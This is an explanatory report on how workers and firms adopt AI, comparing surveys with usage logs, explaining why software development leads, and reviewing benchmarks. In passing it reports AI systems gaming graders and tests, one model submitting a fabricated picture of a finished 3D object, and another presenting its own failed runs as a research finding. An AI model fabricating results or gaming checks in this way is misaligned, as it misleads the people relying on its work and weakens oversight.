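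"Shallow" here refers to how many workers in each occupation have adopted AI, not how much they use it. Separate evidence suggests that use is also light. In November 2025, 41% of workers used generative AI for their job and 35% had done so in the past week, but only 12% had used it every day that week. Among people who use AI at work, average weekly hours of use were roughly flat between November 2024 and May 2026. Established users may have stopped finding new uses, or they may be using it more while newcomers, who use it less, hold the average down.

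### Does exposure predict adoption?

If people adopted AI wherever it was useful, and exposure scores were accurate, occupations with higher scores would have higher adoption. Bick and colleagues tested this by calculating how much of the variation in adoption across occupations each score explained, with 100% meaning a perfect prediction.

The researchers report a range of 5% to 53%. A score that compares the abilities an occupation requires with what AI systems have been shown to do explained the most, at 53%. A score based on the overlap between job tasks and patents explained 23%. A 2018 score, designed for machine learning before the chatbot era, explained just 0.6%, but the researchers leave it out of their range.

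The 5% and a figure of about 50% come from two versions of a score that rates whether a language model could at least double a worker's productivity on a task. The narrow version counts only what the model could do by itself, and the broad version also counts what it could do with extra software built around it. The broad version fits much better, perhaps because current products can do far more than the bare chatbots of 2023.

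For individual tasks, the range was 7% to 44%. The scores were much worse at predicting whether a particular person uses AI. A person's exact occupation explains about 18% of the variation between workers, and the two best scores explain about half that.

The table compares adoption in several occupations with the rate that Bick and colleagues would expect from the broad exposure score.

| Occupation | Actual adoption | Expected from exposure |
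|---|---|---|
| Information security analysts | 85% | 57% |
| Chief executives | 80% | 52% |
| Special education teachers | 71% | 39% |
| Insurance claims and policy clerks | 34% | 61% |
| Operations research analysts | 33% | 61% |
| Customer service representatives | 30% | 61% |
| Bank tellers | 18% | 52% |
| Medical secretaries | 17% | 61% |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 8% | 54% |

Medical secretaries and information security analysts have similar exposure to AI, but the analysts are five times as likely to use it. Operations research analysts, who build mathematical models of how organisations run, also use AI much less than expected, even though their work is technical. Some of these rates may be based on few respondents, because the study included any occupation with at least 20. With only 20 respondents, a rate of 75% could easily be off by almost 20 percentage points in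 either direction.

### Why clerical workers use AI less than predicted

The shortfall among clerical workers is less likely to be noise, because it appears in so many related jobs. Bick and colleagues suggest that some barriers to adoption come from the worker, such as limited technical skills or little reason to get more done, and others come from the task. Clerks often follow standard procedures and handle confidential records, and their employers may not allow them to paste a patient's file into a chatbot. Many of the tasks with unexpectedly low adoption involve medical decisions or checking documents for compliance, where mistakes have serious consequences.

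The researchers didn't test these explanations directly, and there are others. The exposure scores could be wrong for these jobs, since receptionists spend much of their day dealing with people in person. The survey could also miss AI that works in place of a clerk. If a clinic installs a system that answers the phone, its receptionist may truthfully say she doesn't use AI, even though AI now does part of her old job.

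Chief executives and special education teachers, by contrast, have a lot of freedom in how they do their jobs, and both groups use AI more than expected. Bick and colleagues think this freedom makes it easier to experiment with AI.

AI use depends even more on the individual than on the job. Some people use AI for nearly everything and others for almost nothing, even when they do similar work. The task someone is doing explains only 11% of the variation in whether they use AI for it. Adding the worker's identity raises this to 44%, while adding age, sex, race and education instead raises it only to 13%.

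One reason may be that people learn to use AI for one task and then start using it for others. Among workers who used AI for at least one task, those who had been using it six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks on average. But enthusiasts probably start earlier and use AI for more tasks, so this comparison can't separate the effect of learning from that of enthusiasm.

To get around that problem, Bick and colleagues looked at people whose other tasks are ones for which workers in general tend to use AI. If learning carries over between tasks, these people should also use AI more for the task in question, however keen they are personally, and the researchers found that they do. When the share of their other tasks done with AI is ten percentage points higher, their chance of using it for that task is five to seven points higher. This supports the learning explanation as long as keen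 people don't choose jobs with AI-friendly tasks. The researchers could only partly rule out that they do, because people in the same detailed occupation have tasks too similar to compare. If the learning explanation is right, adoption should deepen as today's users gain experience, even without better models.

### Europe and other countries

European workers show a similar pattern, at a lower level. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) draws on face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 countries, most of them conducted in the first half of 2024. Across Europe, 12% used generative AI for their job, with national rates ranging from under 3% to about 25%. The US rate was 33% in August 2024, but that survey was online, which may explain some of the difference. The European figures are also too old to show how many people use AI there now.

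As in the US, workers in more exposed occupations were more likely to use AI. Exposure was more strongly linked to use among workers who had a university education, did abstract reasoning in their jobs or had a say in workplace decisions. The link did not vary with how routine the job was or with the size of the workplace. These results fit the idea that skills and autonomy help explain the clerical shortfall, and are slight evidence against repetitive work itself being the cause. The link between exposure and use was also stronger in countries where more people regularly use computers at work and in those where employers provide more training.

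Researchers disagree about how much employers influence AI adoption. Bick and colleagues earlier attributed much of the gap between the US and Europe to how strongly employers encourage AI use. Henseke puts more weight on workers' own skills and influence, and points to German evidence that workers often adopt AI informally. They could both be right, since employers can encourage the use of tools that some workers have already found. In a Danish study that Henseke cites, people who hadn't adopted AI most often said they needed training, and employers' restrictions were another leading barrier.

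Light use is also common among executives outside the US. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. In the survey, 69% of firms used AI, and more than two-thirds of the executives used it regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Neither this survey nor Henseke's covers Asia, so they don't show whether adoption is equally shallow there.

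## How much does the concentration depend on what is counted?

In surveys, software developers are about twice as likely as the average US worker to use AI at work. In Claude's usage records, computing's share of use is 7.5 times its share of employment. Both figures can be right because they count different things. The surveys count people across the whole workforce, while the records count conversations among one company's customers, sorted by a classifier without information about who is typing.

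### The concentration ratio

Computing accounts for 30% of Claude sessions in spring 2026 and 4% of US jobs, and dividing the first share by the second gives its concentration ratio of 7.5. A ratio of 1 would mean that an occupation's share of AI use equals its share of jobs. The other 96% of jobs account for 70% of sessions, a ratio of 0.73, so Claude use per job is about ten times as high in computing as elsewhere.

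The ratio's maximum is lower for occupations with a larger share of jobs, which makes it risky to compare large occupations with small ones. If a group accounted for all AI use in the economy, it would score 25 if it had 4% of jobs but only about 8 if it had 12%.

We can also calculate the ratio by counting users, dividing the group's adoption rate by the overall rate. In FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, 77.6% of computer and mathematical workers used generative AI for their jobs in the second quarter of 2026. The rate for all workers was 45%, so the ratio was 1.7, up from 1.6 in the summer of 2024. Adoption among computing workers rose by 23 percentage points over that period, but adoption elsewhere grew by nearly the same proportion.

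### Ten workers and one coding agent

An invented example shows that these measures can give very different results. Suppose a firm has ten workers, including one programmer, and five of the ten use AI in a given week. Four office workers each send a chatbot 15 messages, and each exchange uses 1,000 tokens. The programmer gives a coding agent 40 instructions, each of which uses 50,000 tokens because the agent reads files, writes code, runs tests and tries again.

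| What we count | Programmer | Other nine workers | Software's share | Concentration ratio | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 | 4 | 20% | 2 | How many people does AI reach? |
| Messages | 40 | 60 | 40% | 4 | How often do people turn to it? |
| Tokens | 2,000,000 | 60,000 | 97% | 9.7 | Where does the computing go? |

None of these measures counts finished work. If the agent wasted half its tokens on failed attempts, a better agent could do the same work with a million, and software's share of tokens would still be 94%.

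The measures also respond to different kinds of diffusion. If another office worker starts sending 15 messages a week, software's share of users falls from 20% to 17%, but its share of tokens falls by less than one percentage point. If the accountant, who already uses the chatbot, gives an agent ten jobs of 50,000 tokens each, software's share of tokens falls to 78% and its share of users doesn't change. A survey of only whether people use AI would miss agents spreading into accounting, while thousands of new chatbot users would barely show up in a token count.

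Software's share would probably be even larger if measured by spending. Anthropic reported that 54% of Claude Code sessions ran on Opus, its more capable and more expensive line of models, compared with 10% of chat and Cowork conversations.

### The same tasks in a survey and in chat logs

Bick and colleagues compared their survey of workers with logs from Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, sorting all four into the same 332 O*NET work activities. The survey counts each worker who uses AI for a task once for that task, however often they use it, while the logs count messages or conversations.

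| Source | Share of use in the top ten activities | Largest activity | Its share | Correlation with the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 22% | Directing an organisation's operations | 4.1% | – |
| Claude | 46% | Designing computer systems or applications | 16.7% | 0.34 |
| ChatGPT | 53% | Editing written material | 15.1% | 0.11 |
| Copilot | 61% | Gathering information | 23.2% | 0.10 |

The logs don't agree much better with one another than with the survey. On a scale where 1 means that two sources' shares rise and fall together perfectly, the correlation is 0.38 between ChatGPT and Claude and only 0.08 between Claude and Copilot, and every pair is below 0.4. The sources agree more on how activities rank than on their exact shares, with rank correlations from 0.35 to 0.69.

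Bick and colleagues think much of the disagreement comes from the classifiers. O*NET describes many activities by their purpose, which a classifier often can't tell from the text. When an economics professor uses AI to help analyse data for a paper, the matching O*NET activity is researching a topic in their field. A classifier that doesn't have the user's occupation may instead choose analysing data, which O*NET doesn't list for economics professors. Work from many occupations therefore gets classified under generic activities. Editing made up 15% of ChatGPT use, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists it. Far more people than that edit, but O*NET includes a lawyer's editing, for example, under drafting legal documents.

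The same problem probably inflates software's share, because a classifier may count a biologist's request for a script as designing computer systems. That activity alone accounts for about 61% of the total squared difference between Claude's logs and the survey.

It may also explain an odd result in the Technology Policy Institute's *Measuring AI Intensity by Occupation*, which calculated concentration ratios from US conversations with Claude in August 2025. Writers and media workers had the highest ratio, at 12.3, while computer occupations had only 3.3. Editing done by people in any job can count as writers' work, which would raise the writers' ratio. Scott Wallsten, who wrote the paper, attributes the low computing ratio to programmers using AI through the API instead of the chatbot, but the employment share in the denominator matters more. The paper puts computer occupations at 7.7% of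 employment, about twice Anthropic's figure for the whole computer and mathematical group. With a 4% share, the same usage would give a ratio of 6.4.

Misfiling can't be the whole explanation for the gap between logs and surveys, however. In Bick and colleagues' framework, the number of chats about a task is the product of three things:

chats = how common the task is × the share of people doing it who use AI × the chats needed each time

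The survey measures the first two but not the third. Designing computer systems made up 2.0% of AI use in the survey and 16.7% in Claude's logs. If the classifier made no mistakes and Claude's users were typical, this task would need about eight times as many conversations as the average task to explain the gap. That is quite plausible for programming, so some of the apparent error may be intensity that the survey doesn't record.

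Merging the 332 activities into 37 broader ones raises the correlation between the survey and the Claude data from 0.34 to 0.54, and merging them into nine raises it only to 0.56. Confusion between similar activities therefore explains some of the disagreement, but a lot remains. The periods also differ, since the survey ran from August 2025 to May 2026 and the Claude data came out in March 2025. The Copilot conversations date from January to September 2024 and come from a free consumer chatbot, according to *Working with AI* (2025).

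### Which company's customers, and which product

Even a perfect classifier would describe only the people who use a particular product. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) compares the tasks in Anthropic's February 2026 data with US employment. The table shows the ratios calculated from its figures. The paper puts computer and mathematical jobs at 3.4% of employment instead of 4%, which makes the ratios somewhat higher.

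| Occupational group | Share of employment | Share of Claude.ai | Ratio | Share of Claude API | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 3.4% | 32.3% | 9.5 | 51.7% | 15.2 |
| Arts, design and media | 1.4% | 10.4% | 7.4 | 5.2% | 3.7 |
| Life, physical and social science | 0.9% | 6.3% | 7.0 | 4.4% | 4.9 |
| Education and libraries | 5.8% | 13.5% | 2.3 | 3.1% | 0.5 |
| Office and administrative support | 11.8% | 9.4% | 0.8 | 17.6% | 1.5 |
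| Business and financial | 6.7% | 4.8% | 0.7 | 3.5% | 0.5 |
| Food preparation and serving | 8.8% | 0.7% | 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.01 |

Computing's ratio is only moderately higher than those of the arts and science on the chat website, but it is three times that of the next group in the API. Office support also has a higher ratio in the API than in chat, which is consistent with companies automating some clerical tasks through their own programs while few clerks use AI themselves.

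Yin and Ogut attribute the difference between chat and the API to who uses each, because Anthropic applies the same classifier to both. That conclusion is probably too strong, because the API data count separate requests, and a coding agent breaks one job into many of them. The two datasets therefore differ in what they count as well as in who the users are.

The ratio also depends on the provider. In Anthropic's survey of regular Claude users, about 30% of respondents worked in computer and mathematical occupations, the same as those occupations' share of sessions. Claude's ratio is therefore roughly 7.5 whether people or sessions are counted, compared with 1.7 in the national survey. This suggests that Claude's ratio is high mainly because so many of its regular users are computing workers, and less because each of them has more conversations than other users. But the survey excluded people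 with fewer than five sessions in the period, so some of the difference from the national survey could reflect how often people use AI instead of which provider they choose.

The choice between counting jobs and counting tasks matters more for managers. Their ratio is 3.3 when measured by respondents' jobs, but about 0.6 when measured by the tasks in Claude's records.

Other providers' data show less use for software, partly because of what they exclude. Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026), in *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, analysed nearly 15 million interactions with Google's AI products from April 2026. They found some work use in occupations that cover 88% of US employment, but in the median occupation with any use, it appeared in only 21% of tasks. Their classified data exclude paid API use and Google's agentic coding product, where we would expect the heaviest software use. *AI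 in the Enterprise* (2026) covers about 5.5 million sessions of Microsoft's M365 Copilot Chat, an assistant that people use almost entirely for work. It describes use as "broad but uneven", with a shift from looking things up towards writing and communication.

Combining all providers' usage would also give a different result from averaging their percentages. The Technology Policy Institute cites an estimate that ChatGPT had 80% of the chatbot market and Claude 1%. Weighting programming's 4.2% share of consumer ChatGPT messages and software's 38% share of Claude conversations by those market shares gives a combined share of about 5%. This is a rough illustration, since messages and conversations are different units and Claude has grown a lot since the estimate. But it shows that most chatbot use could be unrelated to software even if Claude's records were accurate.

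### Does coding serve other industries?

Counting by occupation may also hide how widely AI's benefits spread, because software built with AI may be used in other industries. If a hospital's programmer uses a coding agent to build a system for scheduling operations, usage records show software work, even though the system helps the hospital provide health care.

Suppose the ten workers in the earlier example run a clinic. All their tokens count as health care if usage is classified by industry, but 97% count as software if it is classified by occupation. If the programmer uses AI to build a booking system that saves the receptionist five hours a week, the receptionist benefits without appearing in any AI provider's records.

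Programmers also serve other industries, which is a good reason not to treat an occupation's share of AI use as its share of the benefits. But this doesn't reduce the concentration ratio, because the 4% of employment in the denominator already includes programmers at banks and hospitals. Accountants and lawyers work in those industries too, so serving them can't by itself explain why programmers use AI so much more.

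The argument matters for forecasts about lawyers' and accountants' work only if the new code takes over some of that work. A coding agent might, for example, write a program that matches invoices to payments and then runs every night without using AI. Token counts would miss that later automation. But a company could also build a program that nobody uses, and the records would look the same. Iscenko and colleagues acknowledge that their data don't capture the final product a user is working towards. Some code also doesn't serve an employer in any industry. Anthropic found that on weekends, Claude Code use shifts towards games, trading and designing AI agents.

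To find out how much coding helps other industries, researchers would need to measure the effects of the software where it is used, rather than count coding sessions. For example, they could compare the hours that clinics spend on bookings before and after they install a booking system.

### What survives every measure

Misclassification alone cannot explain software's large lead over other work. Computing accounts for 51.7% of Claude's API use but 3.4% of employment. For misclassification to account for the whole gap, about 93% of the API requests classified as computing would have to belong to other occupations. For Claude.ai, the figure is about 89%.

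Counting finished jobs instead of tool calls would make a bigger difference. Software accounted for 49.7% of the tool calls in Anthropic's study of agents. If every software job took ten times as many calls as any other job, software's share of finished jobs would be only about 9%, and its concentration ratio would fall from about 12 to a little over 2. The factor of ten is an assumption, but it shows how much of the concentration could come from software jobs taking more calls.

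The concentration almost disappears in consumer ChatGPT messages, where programming's 4.2% share is close to computing's share of employment. But most of these messages are personal, and the count excludes coding agents, so comparing that share with employment understates how much programmers use AI in their jobs.

In measures of AI use at work that cover the whole computing group, the group leads by roughly two to one even when we count users or adjust heavily for the number of steps. Ratios of 10 or more come from counting the volume of work that passes through agents and the API. These ratios are good evidence of where computing power is used, but they don't show that software accounts for a similar share of the useful work AI does.

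## Why did software development come first?

Software came first mainly because programmers can easily find and undo an AI system's mistakes. Easy checking also helped AI companies train better coding models, which at least some of them wanted for their own research. Programmers' technical skill and freedom to choose their tools explain less, since chief executives and financial advisers are about as likely to use AI as software developers are, though developers hand over more of their work to it.

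### Tests, repositories and version control

Suppose an online shop promises free delivery on orders over £50 but charges for it anyway, and a programmer asks a coding agent to fix the bug.

Many software projects have automated tests, which are small programs that run the code and compare the result with the right answer. One test might place a pretend order for £60 and check that delivery is free. An AI agent can run hundreds of these tests in a few minutes and fix whatever fails before the programmer reads its code.

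The agent can also find most of the information it needs in one place. Programmers keep a project's code in a repository, a shared store that usually includes instructions and a history of past changes. The agent can search the repository for a specific piece of code, such as the part that calculates delivery charges.

If the fix turns out to be wrong, the programmer can reverse it, because version control software records every change and can restore any earlier state of the project. It also lets the agent work on a separate copy, so its changes reach customers only after someone approves them.

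These protections are incomplete. Tests catch only the errors that someone thought to test for, and many old systems have few tests. Restoring an earlier version of the code doesn't refund customers whom the faulty version overcharged. But a lawyer who asks an AI model for a memo on whether a client can end a lease has much less to rely on. No automated test can show whether the memo's argument is right. Some of the relevant facts may exist only in a colleague's memory of a phone call, and once the client has acted on bad advice, the lawyer can't undo that by restoring an earlier draft.

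### When handing over a task pays

A simple rule combines these differences:

net gain = time saved − checking time − (chance of an error × cost of the error)

Time saved is the time the task would have taken by hand, minus the time spent giving instructions. The chance of an error is the chance that the check misses one. The cost of an error can also be measured in hours, by dividing any money lost by the worker's hourly rate. A good repository raises the time saved because the programmer has less to explain. Tests cut the checking time, and version control lowers the cost of an error.

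The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Code change | Legal memo |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| Checking time | 0.5 hours | 2 hours |
| Chance that an error gets through | 10% | 5% |
| Cost of that error | 2 hours | 40 hours |
| Chance × cost | 0.2 hours | 2 hours |
| Net gain | 2.3 hours | −1 hour |

In this example, an error is half as likely to get through in the memo as in the code, but the lawyer still loses an hour by delegating. A model that halved the chance of an error in the memo, to 2.5%, would only let the lawyer break even. A tool that verified every citation and cut checking from two hours to 45 minutes would save the lawyer a quarter of an hour overall.

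The lawyer can still gain by asking for less. Suppose she asks only for a list of relevant cases, which saves one hour and takes 15 minutes to check, with a 1% chance of the same 40-hour mistake. On average, she gains about 20 minutes. The rule predicts roughly what the surveys found outside software, where many people use AI but mostly for parts of their work.

It also predicts differences among programmers. If the code change affected a bank's payment system and an error wasted 100 hours instead of two, delegating the change would lose 7.5 hours on average. The bank's programmers might still use an agent, but they would spend longer checking its work and save less time.

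The rule leaves out the price of the AI, which seems to have mattered little. In API records from August 2025, Anthropic found that computing tasks dominated use even though they cost over 50% more than sales tasks. Among otherwise similar tasks, those that cost 10% less were used only about 3% more. The rule also doesn't account for users doing other things while an agent works, which makes long tasks more attractive to delegate than appears from the table.

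### Supplying the context

In the same September 2025 study, Anthropic argued that a lack of information holds back complex business uses. A company that wants Claude to reorganise part of a large program can give it access to the repository. But a sales strategy for an important customer depends partly on the customer database and partly on what account managers, marketing staff and people outside the firm know.

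The researchers tested this by comparing how much text customers supplied for each task with how much Claude produced, treating longer outputs as a rough sign of more complex work. Across tasks, a 1% longer input was associated with a 0.38% longer output. If that relationship held throughout, a task with twice the output would need about six times the input. Customers pay for every token they send, so they have a reason to send only what the task requires.

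Anthropic concluded that access to information might limit complex uses more than the model's ability does, and that some firms would have to reorganise their data before they could benefit. The evidence that complex tasks need a lot of context is stronger than the evidence that firms give up because they can't supply it. API records contain only the tasks that customers sent, so they can't show how many others, such as developing a sales strategy, firms never attempted. The researchers also acknowledge that some models do worse with very long inputs, which would be a limit of the model rather than of how the firm organises its data.

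Agents have improved a great deal since August 2025, and they can now search files and find much of the context themselves. This helps an accountant whose records are scattered across five systems, if the employer gives the agent access to all of them, but the agent still can't retrieve a conversation that nobody wrote down.

A missing piece of context, a step the model reasons through badly, or a rule requiring a person's approval can by itself stop a task completely. Writing code avoids most of these obstacles. Anthropic suggests that they are one reason use is so concentrated, with the least-used 80% of task categories accounting for only 10.5% of API use. But some tasks are simply rare, such as negotiating circus contracts, an example the researchers give.

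### How checks also train the models

Automatic checks also help AI companies to train their models, through a method called reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. One common version works like this for code:

1. The company gives the model a repository with a known fault, and keeps a set of tests that the corrected code should pass.
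2. The model makes several separate attempts at a repair, say eight.
3. A computer runs the tests and gives each attempt 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
4. Suppose two attempts pass. The average score is 0.25, so the successful attempts are 0.75 above average and the others 0.25 below it.
5. The training program adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the steps in the successful attempts become more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely.
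6. The company repeats this with many thousands of other tasks.

Nobody has to read code to grade it. If a lawyer needed half an hour to grade each attempt at a memo, eight attempts at each of 10,000 memos would take 40,000 hours, or about 20 years of full-time work. The AI company would also need lawyers who agreed on what makes a good memo.

A company can use another AI model as the grader, but the model in training may then learn to persuade the grader instead of doing the job well. Evidence from the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects, suggests that this is a serious problem. People grade the projects, but the index's makers, the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, also tried AI judges. According to *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, the AI judges ranked the models roughly correctly but overestimated the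 success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 nearly threefold. In one 3D-modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted a fabricated picture of the finished object, which a judge could detect only by opening the 3D file and inspecting the shape.

Tests can have this flaw too, since a model can learn to write code that passes them without solving the underlying problem. But a programmer can easily add more tests and hide them from the model.

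If automatic scoring matters this much, progress should have sped up most in subjects that allow it. The research group Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that work without easy checks may not have sped up as much. Progress didn't accelerate in the same way on WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning problems that gives models no external tools, although there was only about a year of earlier data for comparison. *Have AI capabilities accelerated* suggests that companies have not focused their recent training on that setup. This fits the idea that targeted training produced the acceleration, but because AI companies deliberately concentrated on programming and mathematics, it doesn't separate the effect of easy checking from the effect of effort.

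Reinforcement learning probably did more to widen software's lead than to create it. Computing tasks were already the most common use of Claude.ai in January 2025, before Anthropic had released its first reasoning model, the type of model most associated with reinforcement learning. Earlier models could already write useful code, partly because they had learned from the large amount of code that programmers had published, whereas law firms don't publish their memos.

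Easy checking can make a model good at a task, but heavy use also requires many people who are paid to do that task. In mathematics, for example, computers can check a formal proof at least as reliably as a program, and models have become extremely good at the subject, but few employers need proofs.

### What AI companies wanted

AI companies had their own reasons to favour coding, including speeding up their own research. OpenAI has been the most explicit about this. In its September 2026 post *Research acceleration*, the company said it aims to build, by March 2028, an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision. It said it had already built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. AI research consists largely of writing code, running experiments and analysing the results, so a better coding agent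 is a direct step towards an automated researcher.

OpenAI argues that automated research would make AI cheaper for everyone and could help with safety, for example by finding ways to defend against dangerous agents. By that argument, concentrating on software now would help bring broad benefits later. This holds only if the cheaper, more capable models are useful to people such as nurses and accountants, which better coding alone doesn't guarantee.

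AI developers' staff also use their own products heavily. OpenAI's researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, and their use has grown faster than other teams' at the company. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* that the most intensive users among them run up as much as $23,000 a day in computing costs. A company whose engineers use its product all day will quickly hear about its faults, while a company building a tool for insurance clerks has to find clerks to ask.

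Revenue is a simpler motive, given how much Claude Code brings in. But its sales don't show whether AI companies created the demand or followed it. Programmers were pasting code into chatbots before anyone sold them an agent, which suggests the companies were at least partly following their customers.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's preference for coding probably made their coding tools better and brought them out sooner. But both companies also sell general assistants to large employers, and the preference for coding doesn't explain why people with the same general assistant give it such different amounts of work.

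### Skill and freedom

Programmers had some advantages in adopting coding agents. Early agents ran in a terminal, a window where the user types commands, which is familiar to programmers and off-putting to most other people. Programmers also spend much of their time reading and correcting other people's code, so they had practice at the main task left when an agent writes the code.

Henseke describes the effort of learning to use AI at work. People have to learn how to phrase requests, judge the answers and fit the tool into what they already do. Much of this effort falls on the worker, even if the product is easy to use. Workers also need room to experiment. A programmer can often try a new tool on a small change the same day, but a bank teller usually can't experiment this way.

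However, freedom can't explain much of the difference in how heavily people use AI. Executives have plenty of freedom, yet they use AI for only an hour or two a week on average. Freedom seems to help people start using AI, but the features of the task have more influence on how much work they hand over. This would also fit the low adoption among clerks.

Skill may have more effect on delegation. The people who delegate whole blog posts to Claude Code may have learned to delegate by doing it with code first. But errors in a blog post are also easy to correct, so we don't know whether the same people would delegate a contract.

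The best test would be to give accountants the same training and freedom as programmers, then compare how much work each group delegates. If skill were the main cause, the gap should mostly disappear. Under the delegation rule, it would shrink for routine bookkeeping, where totals have to match, but persist for tax advice.

### Are models weaker outside software, or just less used there?

Models could also be better at programming than at other jobs. Tests on many kinds of professional work suggest that models are weaker at tasks that call for open-ended judgment or visual design. But they do much better on some legal and financial work than their light use in those fields would imply.

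The best-known measure of software ability is the time horizon, published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits an S-shaped curve that relates a model's chance of success to the length of the task. The time horizon is usually the length at which that chance is 50%. A horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, however long the model itself takes.

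In March 2025, models' longest time horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026 on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation. They were also improving at work that is hard to score, but from a lower level.

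Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its employees judged none of the results useful. It also reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These statements are hard to reconcile, but according to either one, the models' judgment lags behind their coding. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to use them to grade legal reasoning.

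Epoch AI made a more direct comparison by testing models on five kinds of its own work, including graphic design and planning research, and grading them by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. They did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on open-ended work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered graphic when asked for one in Epoch's style, despite having many examples to copy.

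This is better evidence of a real difference in ability than a comparison of separate benchmarks, because the same models did all the work for one organisation. However, the work came from a single research group whose staff mostly do analysis and writing. Epoch would also have rejected or revised the models' output on every task, including the coding. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested newer models and again found none that met the standard. Programmers evidently don't need an agent that gets everything right, as long as they can correct its mistakes with little effort.

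The Remote Labor Index sets a stricter test, with 240 projects that freelancers had completed on Upwork. The projects span 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio production, data analysis and web applications, and took the freelancers a median of 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 16.1% of the projects, almost twice the rate of the next model, 新智元 reported. The best score when the index came out in October 2025 was 2.5%. Developers have released stronger models since July, so the best score today is probably higher.

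Some of that improvement came from how the agents were set up. A second agent acted as a demanding client, opening the files, comparing them with the brief and sending the work back for correction. This partly replaces the automated tests that programmers have. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 a project, compared with $50 for its rivals. Even so, it failed at most of the projects. Many of them involve images, sound or 3D objects, so the index is poor evidence of how well AI can do a lawyer's or accountant's work.

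Scores on that kind of office work are much higher. Mercor, which recruits professionals to build AI tests, gives agents multi-hour tasks in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting, using Google's office software. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* with 75.5%, give or take 4.7 percentage points. A score that high requires some competence at legal and financial work. But a benchmark supplies the files and defines what a good answer contains, and real clients often do neither.

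| Test | Kind of work | Best result | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Mostly software, with checkable answers | About 27 hours, at a 50% success rate | November 2026 |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, corporate law and consulting | Score of 75.5% | Late 2026 |
| Epoch AI's own work | Coding, data analysis, planning and design | 65% of grading criteria | October 2026 |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects in 23 fields | 16.1% of projects acceptable | July 2026 |

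These results are in different units, so we can't subtract one from another to find software's lead. The software result may also overstate the models' ability. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can score and leave out the messiness of real work, even in programming. He compares estimates based on benchmarks with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates gave task lengths 33 times as long as OpenAI's data for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. His figures imply that OpenAI's agents reached that success rate only on tasks of about 12 minutes.

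Naam discusses the objection that some of the tasks employees assign may be impossible, which would make the agents look worse than they are. Still, OpenAI's own data show that models aren't uniformly good at software. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November follow-up subtitled *The jagged frontier*, examined how well agents did on work inside the company's research teams. Udinmwen reports that they completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours without help and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run the company's models.

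An agent's chance of success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so an 80% success rate on 12-minute tasks is consistent with a 46% rate on tasks of several hours. How long a task users can delegate therefore depends on how much failure they can tolerate. A programmer who can spot and discard a failed attempt in a few minutes may delegate a three-hour job that succeeds half the time. Someone whose work needs a high success rate on the first try can delegate only much shorter tasks, even if the model is equally good at both jobs.

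That makes it hard to tell whether models are weak at a task or just little used for it. Agents in Anthropic's records do very little legal work, much less than the APEX results would suggest if ability alone determined use. The effort of checking the work, missing context and the serious consequences of errors are more likely explanations than weak models. In graphic design and animation, the models' weakness is enough to explain the low use for now.

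Better models can also make checking less of a problem. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Its staff now partly automate chart-making in their daily work.

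## Who gains most from using AI at work?

Software developers use AI most heavily, but there is no good evidence that they gain the most. Agents help them write far more code, but the increase in finished software is much smaller, about the same size as the gain customer-support workers got from a much older AI tool. Studies of different professions also measure different things, so ranking the professions by benefit is very hard.

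"Gain" can mean at least four things: time saved, higher individual output, higher output for the firm, or higher pay. Suppose a programmer fixes a bug in two hours with AI instead of three. She saves an hour, but her own output rises only if she spends that hour on more work. Her firm's output rises only if colleagues can check and release what she adds. Her pay rises only if her employer shares the proceeds or a rival offers her more.

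### More code, but not much more finished software

The most detailed evidence on software firms comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026). The paper uses records from Jellyfish, a company whose product helps firms track their engineering teams' work. Its August 2026 version covers about 300 million work events, including code changes, assigned tasks and calendar meetings, at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026.

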